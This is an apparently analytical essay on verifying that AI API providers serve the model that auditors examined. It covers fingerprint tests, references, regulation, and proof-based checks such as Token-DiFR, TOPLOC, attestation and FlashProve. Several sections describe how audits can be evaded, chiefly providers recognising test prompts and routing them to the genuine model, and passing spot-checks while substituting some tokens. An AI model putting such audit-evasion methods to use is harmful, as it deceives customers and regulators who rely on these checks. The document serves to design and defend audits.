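Researchers have reported spoofing of fingerprint audits of language models, which is like adding sugar to watered milk to hide the water. The natural defence in both cases is to combine unrelated tests. A provider that can imitate the genuine model's answers to factual questions would still have to match the digits it gives when asked for random ones, or its log-probabilities.

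Providers can also prevent an auditor from taking the measurement. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers removed or restricted some API features after researchers showed that these could be used to reconstruct a model's full next-token scores. The providers had a legitimate reason, since those scores can reveal details of a model's design. But most endpoints also withhold log-probabilities, which auditors need for the most sensitive test.

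A regulator could require providers to supply log-probabilities to approved auditors. But if only auditors could get them, the provider would know that any request for log-probabilities came from an auditor.

### When the provider recognises the test

Unlike a farmer, who can't give the tester different milk from the same tank, a provider can choose which model answers each request after seeing it. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming requests with known test questions, sends the matches to the genuine model, and uses a cheaper model for everything else. The test would miss this substitution because its questions reach only the audited model.

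Volkswagen similarly designed cars to behave differently during a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 diesel cars sold since 2008. Software in these cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official emissions test. The emissions controls worked fully during the test, but in normal driving the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

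Partial recognition is a problem too. If a provider substitutes a share ε of ordinary requests but recognises a fraction r of the auditor's and answers those honestly, the share that the auditor sees is only

(1 − r)ε.

For example, a provider that substitutes 30% of requests but recognises two thirds of the test requests appears to substitute only 10%. In the earlier quantisation example, the test would then need about 500 requests instead of 80. If the provider recognises every test request, no number of requests would be enough.

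### Making the test look like ordinary use

An auditor can make the test harder to recognise by sending prompts that customers might send and replacing them often. KBF suits this fairly well. Fang and colleagues changed the format of its questions in four ways, for example by sending them one at a time or without fixed instructions about how to answer, and every version detected all the substitutions they tried with no false alarms. A cheap model can also reword the questions, and an auditor can generate new ones. But few customers ask about one boiling point or drug half-life after another, so a provider could still recognise the test by its subject. The researchers also say that KBF can't protect against a provider who recognises every question.

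The single letter "x" used for log-probability tracking is very easy to recognise as a prompt, but the method doesn't depend on it. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the shortest. An auditor could therefore use ordinary questions at a slightly higher cost. B3IT is harder to disguise because it needs prompts with ties. The rank-based test uses ordinary prompts, and Zhu and colleagues designed it to avoid a recognisable pattern.

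Even a naturally worded test can miss a change if the provider knows who is asking. According to Fang and colleagues, routing can depend on the user's account and the time of a request as well as on its content. Auditors should therefore buy access anonymously, through several ordinary accounts, and use those accounts for other work between tests.

Auditors must also buy the same product as the customers they want to protect. On the seven reseller platforms with two price levels for Claude models, answers from the cheaper versions differed from the stored answers about 16% of the time on average, compared with 5 to 8% for the more expensive versions. An auditor who bought only the expensive version would have missed most of the problem. Anonymous accounts don't help if a provider serves every new customer the audited model for the first month and switches later.

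Tests on customers' stored traffic avoid this difficulty. Many businesses keep the prompts they send and the answers they receive. If some agreed to hand over a random selection, an auditor with the genuine weights could score those answers, as API-TAIL and the rank-based test do, or send the same prompts to the genuine model and compare the results. Because the provider would have answered before anyone chose which requests to examine, it could pass only by serving these customers the genuine model all along.

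It has practical limits. Stored prompts may contain medical records or trade secrets that the customer may not be free to share. The auditor also has to know the settings and system prompt used for each answer. A customer who wants a refund might alter the records, so the provider would need to keep signed copies or some other proof of what it sent. If a model's weights are secret, the auditor would have to send the prompts to the developer's own endpoint, which doesn't help if the developer is under suspicion.

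### Making cheating unprofitable

Since no test will catch every cheat, the penalty has to make up for those that escape. If cheating saves a provider an amount s between audits, and each audit catches it with probability p, a provider that cares only about money will lose by cheating if the fine F satisfies

pF > s, or F > s/p.

At the prices Fang and colleagues recorded in March 2026, a reseller handling a million requests a month, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would pay $17,500 a month for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1,650 for Kimi K2. If it sold access to Claude Opus 4.6 but used Kimi K2 for 30% of requests, it would save about $4,755 a month. If a monthly audit catches the substitution half of the time, any fine above $9,510 makes the substitution unprofitable. If the reseller recognises most tests and the chance of detection drops to 5%, the fine has to exceed $95,100,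 or 20 months of savings.

Large fines make false alarms more serious. IRIS failed honest endpoints 1.7% of the time on average in its main trial. If every failed test led to a fine of $95,100, an honest reseller would pay about $1,600 a month on average, a third of what the cheat saves. Fines of that size therefore need stronger evidence than one failed test.

A fine also works only if the authorities can collect it, and a reseller that operates through undocumented routes can close down and reopen under another name. A fine based only on the provider's saving doesn't account for accidents, from which the provider gains nothing, or for harm to users, which may be far greater than the saving. Such a fine would be too small if the substitute model gave dangerous medical advice.

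Volkswagen's case suggests a large fine can't fully make up for a small chance of detection. US law allowed penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for 482,000 cars, but Volkswagen still sold cars with the software for about seven years. It presumably expected nobody to compare the official test with ordinary driving. In January 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of the cost of buying back or repairing the cars.

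## What would serve as the reference, and who would set the limit?

Before anyone can fine a provider for serving the wrong model, they have to establish which model is the right one. This is fairly easy for milk, because an inspector can take a sample at a supervised milking. That isn't possible with a model such as Claude or GPT, because only the developer and the cloud companies that host it have the weights.

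### When the developer is the suspect

Studies of resellers avoid this problem by trusting the developer. Fang and colleagues explicitly assume that a dishonest reseller can choose the model, add hidden prompts and alter the settings, but can't control the official endpoint. Their test, KBF, therefore treats the official endpoint's answers as genuine.

This comparison is circular if the developer is the suspect. If a developer had quietly replaced its flagship with its cheapest model before the auditor collected the reference answers, KBF would build its questions from the cheap model's knowledge, measure how consistently that model answers them, and pass the endpoint.

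Other companies that host the same secret weights offer a partial check. Fang and colleagues took their reference answers for Claude Opus 4.6 from Amazon and those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Google. When they put one set of questions to Sonnet through five routes, between 5.75% and 6.44% of the answers differed from the stored ones. Because the routes agreed this closely, a developer that substituted a much weaker model only on its own endpoint would stand out. But the hosts get their weights from the developer, so if it sent all of them the same altered model, they would still agree with one another.

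### Four possible references

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the developer's current endpoint has four main options:

| Reference | Tests it allows | Cost | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights, run by the auditor | All, including new questions and log-probabilities | Chips to run the model, plus up to about a dollar in API charges | The weights don't change, but the software and settings that honest hosts use do |
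| Answers recorded during the audit | Only those whose questions the auditor asked at the time | About $1.20 per flagship model for KBF | New chips or software can change the answers, and the questions may leak |
| A sealed copy of the weights, held by a third party | All, as with public weights | Chips, plus protection against theft | The holder must keep software and chips that can run it |
| The developer's endpoint at an earlier date | Those that compare an endpoint with its own past | From $0.14 a year | If the auditor keeps renewing it, it loses its connection to the audit |

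Public weights are the best reference where they exist, because the auditor can run them without the provider's help. Gao and colleagues did this with four of Meta's Llama models, but they first had to decide which versions to accept as genuine. They chose 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and counted a difference only if an endpoint's answers departed from both. They also repeated each test ten times and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats found a difference. All the endpoints of Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed, and all of Perplexity's failed. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, but no provider saw the results before publication.)

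Running the model locally costs more than the API charges. The 16-bit weights of Llama-3.1-405B alone need at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues needs 10,000 local answers. Moonshot's full set of checks, with 16 chips running for 15 hours, would cost $720 if each chip rents for $3 an hour.

The published weights may also not be the ones the auditor examined. Llama 4 Maverick's ranking came from a different version of the model than the published one. An auditor can guard against this by keeping a *cryptographic hash* of the audited weights, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one bit of the file does. Anyone can later check a set of weights against the hash. But nobody can calculate the hash from an endpoint's answers, so it can't replace the tests.

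If the weights are secret, the simplest option is to record answers during the audit, when the auditor already has access to the model. KBF's questions would add almost nothing to the price of a safety audit. The recorded answers can also be used to check products built on the model. Fang and colleagues put their questions to two models inside the programming tools Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, and all four combinations of model and tool they tried passed. OpenClaw adds about 30 kilobytes of its own instructions, but only about 5% of answers differed there, which was within the limit.

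When making the recording, the auditor should spread the questions over several days and write down the configuration each time. *Ventor-QTest* tests a served model instance, defined by its version, precision and settings as well as its weights, and allows for a host that switches between instances over time. A recording made in one afternoon might therefore capture only one of them.

When a recording is made, the questions also pass through the developer's servers, so the developer may have a log of every question and answer and could later recognise the test. This is a serious weakness when checking the developer, though it matters little when checking a reseller. It would be safer to record the answers on a machine that the auditor controls.

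A sealed copy solves this, because the auditor can ask it questions the developer has never seen. The auditor could also use it to check answers that customers have kept. British food inspectors similarly divide a formal sample into three parts: one for analysis, one for the business that sold the food and one to keep in case the two sides disagree. Model weights last much longer than milk and cost almost nothing to store.

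Protecting the deposited weights is harder. Developers have a good reason to object to the deposit, because anyone who stole the copy could run the model without its safety measures. The holder would also need to store the serving software and the system prompt, since the same weights can behave differently without them. If the auditor examined the model only through an API, the deposited copy could be of a different model. Asking the copy the audit's recorded questions on the day of the deposit would detect a crude swap.

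The fourth option, comparing the endpoint with its own past, is the cheapest and allows the most sensitive tests, those based on log-probabilities and tied tokens. But it can only detect changes made after the first measurement. Auditors may examine a model before its public endpoint exists, so the developer could release a different model, and the endpoint's earliest answers would already come from the wrong one. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare the endpoint with the audit's recordings on the day of release.

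When a developer keeps its weights secret, I expect most auditors to start with recorded answers, because they require neither a deposit nor extra hardware.

### New versions and silent changes

Developers have good reasons to update their models, and a test must not treat every update as cheating. Lu and colleagues point out that existing tests assume the deployment never changes, so even an authorised change counts against the provider.

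A public register would distinguish declared changes from silent ones. Before changing what an endpoint serves, the developer would enter the date, the new version, its permitted settings and the hash of its weights. The auditor would then record a new reference for that version. If the test detected a change on a date with no entry, the change would count as silent, whether deliberate or accidental.

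A new version is a different model even if it keeps the old name. Once DeepSeek answers requests for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash, a test against the V4 Pro reference should fail, and the reason would be in the register.

Whether a declared version needs a full new audit depends on what has changed. A faster chip probably needs only a short check of the model's refusals. Further training, even a little, deserves more suspicion, because Cao and colleagues found that 1,600 ordinary examples could make a model comply with far more harmful requests.

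### How a renewed reference can hide a decline

Auditors of resellers should renew their reference whenever the official endpoint changes, or they will fail honest resellers. Fang and colleagues advise refreshing the questions when an official endpoint drifts away from its stored answers, as GLM-5's did. Doing the same would be dangerous in an audit of the developer. If the stored answers had come from a safety audit, a refresh would erase the disagreement the auditor was looking for.

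Britain's dairies took a similar risk when they lowered their limit to match a fall in the average FPD without supervising any milkings, since extra water could have caused part of the fall. A language model's developer can also control how quickly the model changes. GLM-5 still passed in mid-May but failed on 10 September, after its disagreement rate had risen by 12.3 percentage points. An auditor who renewed the reference every month and allowed a five-point margin would have caught the rise if it happened all at once, but missed it if it was gradual, at about three points a month.

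Renewing the reference can also move the limit. In March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with 1.3% of its own stored answers, which gives an upper bound, p₀, of about 4.4%. With a new set of questions in September, it disagreed with 6.4%, and the bound rose to nearly 10%. The new questions may have been harder to answer consistently, so the increase isn't evidence that Sonnet got worse. But an endpoint with the same rate of disagreement in both months could fail under the March limit and pass under the September one.

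The remedy is to keep the original reference and test the endpoint against both it and the latest one. The latest reference shows whether the endpoint has just changed, while the original shows how far it has moved since the audit. If the total change since the audit exceeds the limit, the developer should have to get a new audit, however small each change was.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules in Europe or the United States requires a provider to show that the model it serves is the audited one, or sets a numerical limit on how far the two may differ.

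The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to setting a reference and a limit for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial. Providers must also declare how accurate the system is, but they choose the figure themselves.

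General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Developers must keep their technical documentation up to date, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that its developer trains further is still legally the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Training on Cao and colleagues' 1,600 examples would take many thousands of times less computing than that.

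The Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through an API or other technical means. An inspector could use this power to obtain log-probabilities or run an identity test, but developers have no standing duty to provide the results of such a test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 amendment, it can instead get a *predetermined change control plan* authorised in advance. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, their likely benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer proposes the pass marks for each device, and the FDA decides whether to accept the plan.

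The amendment also guards against a drifting reference. New devices often gain clearance by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under such a plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised before those changes. The rule doesn't cover the monitoring of devices in use, but the same principle would stop a series of small updates from replacing the audited model as the reference.

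Most chatbots are not medical devices, and for their developers the US relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
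- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The outside auditor's task is therefore to assess the company's controls. An auditor could decide that good controls include checking which model customers receive, but the commitment doesn't mention such a check. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no way to enforce it.

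On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the outside auditor, form the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

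A separate executive order provides for a 30-day government review period for models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Such a review could produce a good reference if the reviewers recorded the model's answers or kept a hash. Without a reference, they could not check later that the public was getting the model they had reviewed.

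### Who would set the limit?

The British dairy industry sets its own limit, which works reasonably well because dairies are the buyers. If an association of AI developers set the limit, its members would be setting it for what they sell, as if farmers set the limit for their own milk.

Moonshot's pass marks show that a developer can set the limit when other companies host its model. Poor hosting damages the reputation of Moonshot's Kimi models, so the company has reason to be strict with other hosts. It has no such reason to set a strict limit for its own API, which also supplies the reference scores.

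A better arrangement would divide the work, as the FDA does. A regulator or standards body would set the rules for which references are acceptable, how many honest endpoints may fail, and how far an endpoint may move before it needs a new audit. The auditor would measure the audited model and calculate its limit before release. For example, if the rules allowed five percentage points above the genuine model's rate, the limit for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 would have been 9.3%, because its own rate was 4.3%. The developer could propose additional legitimate configurations, but would have to submit them for testing beforehand.

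The auditor's independence would still matter. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to set a limit that the client is likely to fail. If the rule fixes the calculation and the auditor publishes the measurements, others can at least check the limit.

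## What should follow a failed test?

Milk that fails the infrared screen gets a cryoscope reading and sometimes a supervised milking. An endpoint that fails a cheap test should likewise get a more accurate measurement of the answers it has already given and a check that establishes which model is running. Methods exist for each, but they all require the genuine weights, the provider's cooperation, or both.

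### Re-running requests on a trusted copy

Giving the genuine model the same prompt and comparing the answers is an unreliable check. The answers will usually differ even if the models are the same, partly because models choose tokens at random and partly because of rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large Qwen model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it always picked the most probable token.

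Their method, Token-DiFR, eliminates the randomness and then measures how much disagreement is left. Servers generate their random numbers from a starting value, the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Most serving programs add a random number g_i to each token's raw score z_i and pick the token with the highest total,

z_i + T × g_i,

where T is the temperature. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the genuine model would have picked:

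1. The auditor sends a request with a chosen seed and stores the answer.
2. The auditor runs the prompt and the whole answer through the genuine model in a single pass, which gives the raw scores at every position.
3. A program regenerates the random numbers from the seed and finds the winning token at each position.
4. It subtracts the total of the token that the endpoint returned from the winning total. The gap is zero if they are the same token.
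5. It caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with a limit set from honest runs.

Suppose two tokens have raw scores of 5.0 and 4.6, the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, and T is 1. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the genuine model picks the second token. If the endpoint returned the first, the gap is 0.3. Rounding can occasionally cause a small gap like this, but a different model causes larger gaps more often.

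With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, the method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens at 8 bits, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. The method adds no overhead for the provider, and the auditor can process text in a single pass three to five times as fast as a model generates it.

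This precision also helps detect dilution. An auditor can nearly judge a 300-token answer on its own, which is close to the ideal case where 29 requests are enough to detect that 10% of answers come from a substitute model. But the limit for a single answer would have to be one that honest answers very rarely exceed. If 1% of them exceeded it, a quarter of honest endpoints would do so at least once in 29 requests.

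Honest variation is still a problem. One model served with Hugging Face's software produced gaps as large as those from the 8-bit working memory, and Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their honest group. They say users must decide whether to accept such differences. For the same model, a temperature of 1.1 was also hard to distinguish from 1.0 when the honest group included several types of chip.

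The auditor needs the weights, the seed and the provider's method of picking tokens. If the provider does not accept seeds, the auditor can compare the average surprisal of the answers instead, but detecting changes such as quantisation then takes 5 to 10 times as many samples. The comparison is also easy to cheat. When the researchers adjusted a quantised model's temperature until its average matched the original's, detection fell almost to chance.

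Sampling at temperature 0 involves no randomness, so the test needs no seed. Anyone with a copy of a public model can use the method today to check a company hosting that model, without the company's consent. However, a dishonest host could serve the genuine model at temperature 0 and a different one at other temperatures. If a model's weights are secret, only the developer or the holder of a sealed copy can run the check.

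### Records of the model's internal state

A provider willing to change its software can supply more evidence than the model's text output alone. While computing the next token, a model produces thousands of intermediate numbers called *activations*. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens. It compresses each record to 258 bytes by storing the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through the recorded points.

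The auditor later runs the prompt and answer through the genuine model and compares its activations with the record. Computers store each activation as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match.

This limit is easier to justify than most limits for text. Across different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues chose the limit partly from these same results, but the gap is wide enough that this hardly matters. They had no false alarms or misses. Recording took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking took 81 milliseconds.

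Smaller changes are harder to detect. The researchers found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and they expect similar difficulty with slight further training. Activation-DiFR, a related method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently and detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens.

Neither kind of record proves that the genuine model wrote the answer. A provider could write it with a cheap model, run the genuine model once over the result, and record those activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as the provider hoped to save. But if one pass over a text runs three to five times as fast as writing it, the provider could still save much of that money. Token-DiFR would catch this because the cheap model's tokens would not match the seed. The researchers recommend using the two methods together.

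TOPLOC has already been used outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a reasoning model partly on strangers' computers. The project used TOPLOC to audit randomly chosen batches of their work, paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. The contributors could not tell in advance which batches the project would check, so they had a reason to do all the work honestly.

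### Attestation by secure hardware

Publishing a hash of the audited weights doesn't stop a provider from serving a different file. *Attestation* closes this gap by having a chip sign a statement about what it is running:

1. The chip starts the serving program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read or alter.
2. It calculates a hash of the program, and the program calculates a hash of the weights as it loads them.
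3. The chip signs the hashes with a key that only it holds and for which its manufacturer vouches.
4. The auditor checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those recorded at the audit.

The protected program must also sign or encrypt each answer itself. Otherwise a provider could show a valid statement from one machine and answer customers from another.

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead for Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%, but commercial servers rarely handle one request at a time. Flagship models run across many chips, so their overhead could be different.

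Few customers can get this protection yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI offered attested answers through its model API, although Google and Amazon already rent out secure machines. It estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attestation.

### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can also prove mathematically that committed weights produced a given answer, without anyone trusting a chip. These proofs use random checks that take much less computation than repeating the work. For example, to check that AB = C for matrices A, B and C, one can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C almost never passes. A proof system turns every step of the model into equations that such checks can cover. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the verifier learns nothing about the weights.

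Until recently this was too slow to use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves the computation of 4,096 tokens by Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, but an auditor needs proofs for only a few answers. Proofs for 29 answers would cost about $1.90 and give a 95% chance of detecting a substitution that affects 10% of answers.

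Sable reveals some information about the weights, so it suits public models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights, at 111 tokens a second on one H100. At $3 an hour for the chip, a 1,024-token passage would cost less than a cent. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times.

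By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the passage. This is weak evidence about a whole answer, because a cheaper model will often pick the same token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but applies a looser standard.

Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding errors would break the equations. That version doesn't exactly match the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version agreed with the 16-bit model on the most probable token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with its 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to customers, and an auditor would have to audit it. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's version scored within two points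 of the original in general knowledge and school mathematics, but a model can keep such scores while refusing fewer requests.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation, allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. Song wants a cheat who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts to have only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. This takes 105 checks in each of three categories if σ is one half, and 691 in each if σ is a tenth.

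With the default limit of one half, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Sending whole requests to another model would fail, because all of the computation would be wrong. The largest published proof of a complete response seems to be one for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, which took 450 seconds.

In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report a much lower overhead for LLaMA2, 0.97% for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier, who does not need a powerful chip. They measure the method's strength by how well it withstands particular attacks, which is less reassuring than a proof covering every attack.

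The table compares the main options:

| Method | What the provider must do | Measured cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Publish it, or deposit the file | Almost nothing | Doesn't show what is running |
| Token-DiFR | Accept seeds (nothing at temperature 0) | One pass over the text | The auditor needs the weights |
| TOPLOC | Record activations | 0.26 ms per token, 81 ms to check | A cheap model may have written the text |
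| Attestation | Install secure chips and publish hashes | 3 to 15% of output | Users must trust the chip maker |
| Sable | Serve a whole-number version | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | Unsuitable for secret weights |
| FlashProve | Serve a whole-number version | 70 to 95 times the computing | Checks one token by default |

### The case for going straight to hardware

Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend secure hardware as the practical answer. If they are right, a cheap screening test may do little more than delay the real one. Their argument rests on several experiments, most of which involved 8-bit quantisation:

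- Text classifiers did no better than guessing on 8-bit versions, although the same approach had identified different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier research, and different sizes of one model with about 80%.
- Model Equality Testing had some power against 8-bit versions of larger models. When the 8-bit version answered only 20% of requests, the power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.
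- On a broad knowledge test, the scores of all five models changed by less than half a percentage point at 8 bits. A provider that hides its temperature setting could also blame a low score on that.
- The researchers put 100 prompts to commercial hosts of two small models and to their own copies, always taking the most probable token. No host's answers ever matched the local ones exactly.
- Log-probabilities differed between two types of chip and between two serving programs, even within the first 20 tokens.

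An earlier version of the paper called log-probabilities the strongest software technique, but the later abstract says that natural variation in production servers defeats them.

Some of these problems are now easier to handle. Token-DiFR doesn't need exact matches, and averaging log-probabilities over repeated requests removes much of their noise. KBF and API-TAIL catch many cruder substitutions with few false alarms. But such tests can still fail honest providers with unusual settings, so a failure needs confirmation.

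Secure hardware also has weaknesses. Song says that attestation moves the trust to the chip maker's keys and internal software, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from physical signals. It also requires particular chips, and Song says it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Song's method competes with attestation, but Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that users would have to trust the manufacturer and that providers would have to adopt the technology.

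Much of the disagreement is about the smallest change that matters. Cai and colleagues gave software tests one of their hardest tasks, detecting 8-bit versions, which behave almost like the originals. Many rules would permit those versions anyway. A text test is enough for a customer who suspects that a reseller is selling a small model as GPT-5, but an auditor worried that 4-bit weights have reduced a model's refusals by a fifth needs a more sensitive test.

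The choice of test also depends on whether the provider will cooperate. Shadow APIs are unlikely to install secure chips that would expose them, and only text tests work without changes to their systems. Large developers keep their weights secret, which rules out most independent re-running, but regulators can find these developers and require attestation. Text tests are therefore the better starting point for resellers, and the case for hardware is strongest for large developers.

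### From failure to verdict

The evidence supports the following sequence, in which each step costs more than the last and fewer endpoints reach it:

1. **Screen.** If the endpoint passes, the auditor does nothing until the next test, on a date the provider can't predict.
2. **Repeat.** If it fails, the auditor saves the answers and repeats the test on another day from another account, putting the same questions to the reference. If the reference has changed too, the auditor looks for a declared update and, if there is none, investigates the developer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, only one honest endpoint in 400 would fail twice by chance, but one with unusual settings may fail every time.
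3. **Collect evidence.** Before contacting the provider, the auditor gathers answers suitable for re-running, either at temperature 0 or with known seeds. A provider that knows it is under investigation can switch back to the genuine model, but it can't change answers it has already given.
4. **Ask for an explanation.** The provider gets a fixed time to declare its precision, system prompt, settings and serving software. The auditor then runs the reference in that configuration and compares again. If the results match and the rules permit the configuration, the endpoint passes, and the configuration joins the list of legitimate ones.
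5. **Confirm.** If the explanation doesn't account for the failure, the method depends on who holds the weights. For public models, the auditor re-runs the saved answers. For a reseller of a secret model, the developer can do it. If the developer is the suspect, the auditor needs a sealed copy, attestation or a cryptographic proof.

A host's explanation for a failed test means little unless someone checks it. The host that Parikh found selling Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick had an explanation, which an auditor could have tested by running Meta's 8-bit release and comparing the token counts.

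If the original audit was about safety, a short comparison of refusals should start at the second step, alongside the repeat test, because users may be at risk whatever caused the failure.

Some providers will refuse to explain a failed test or to take part in a confirmatory one. Four refused to explain when Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes. Refusal doesn't prove substitution, so it shouldn't lead to a fine for cheating. But the provider should lose the right to advertise the endpoint's audit until it shows which model it is serving.
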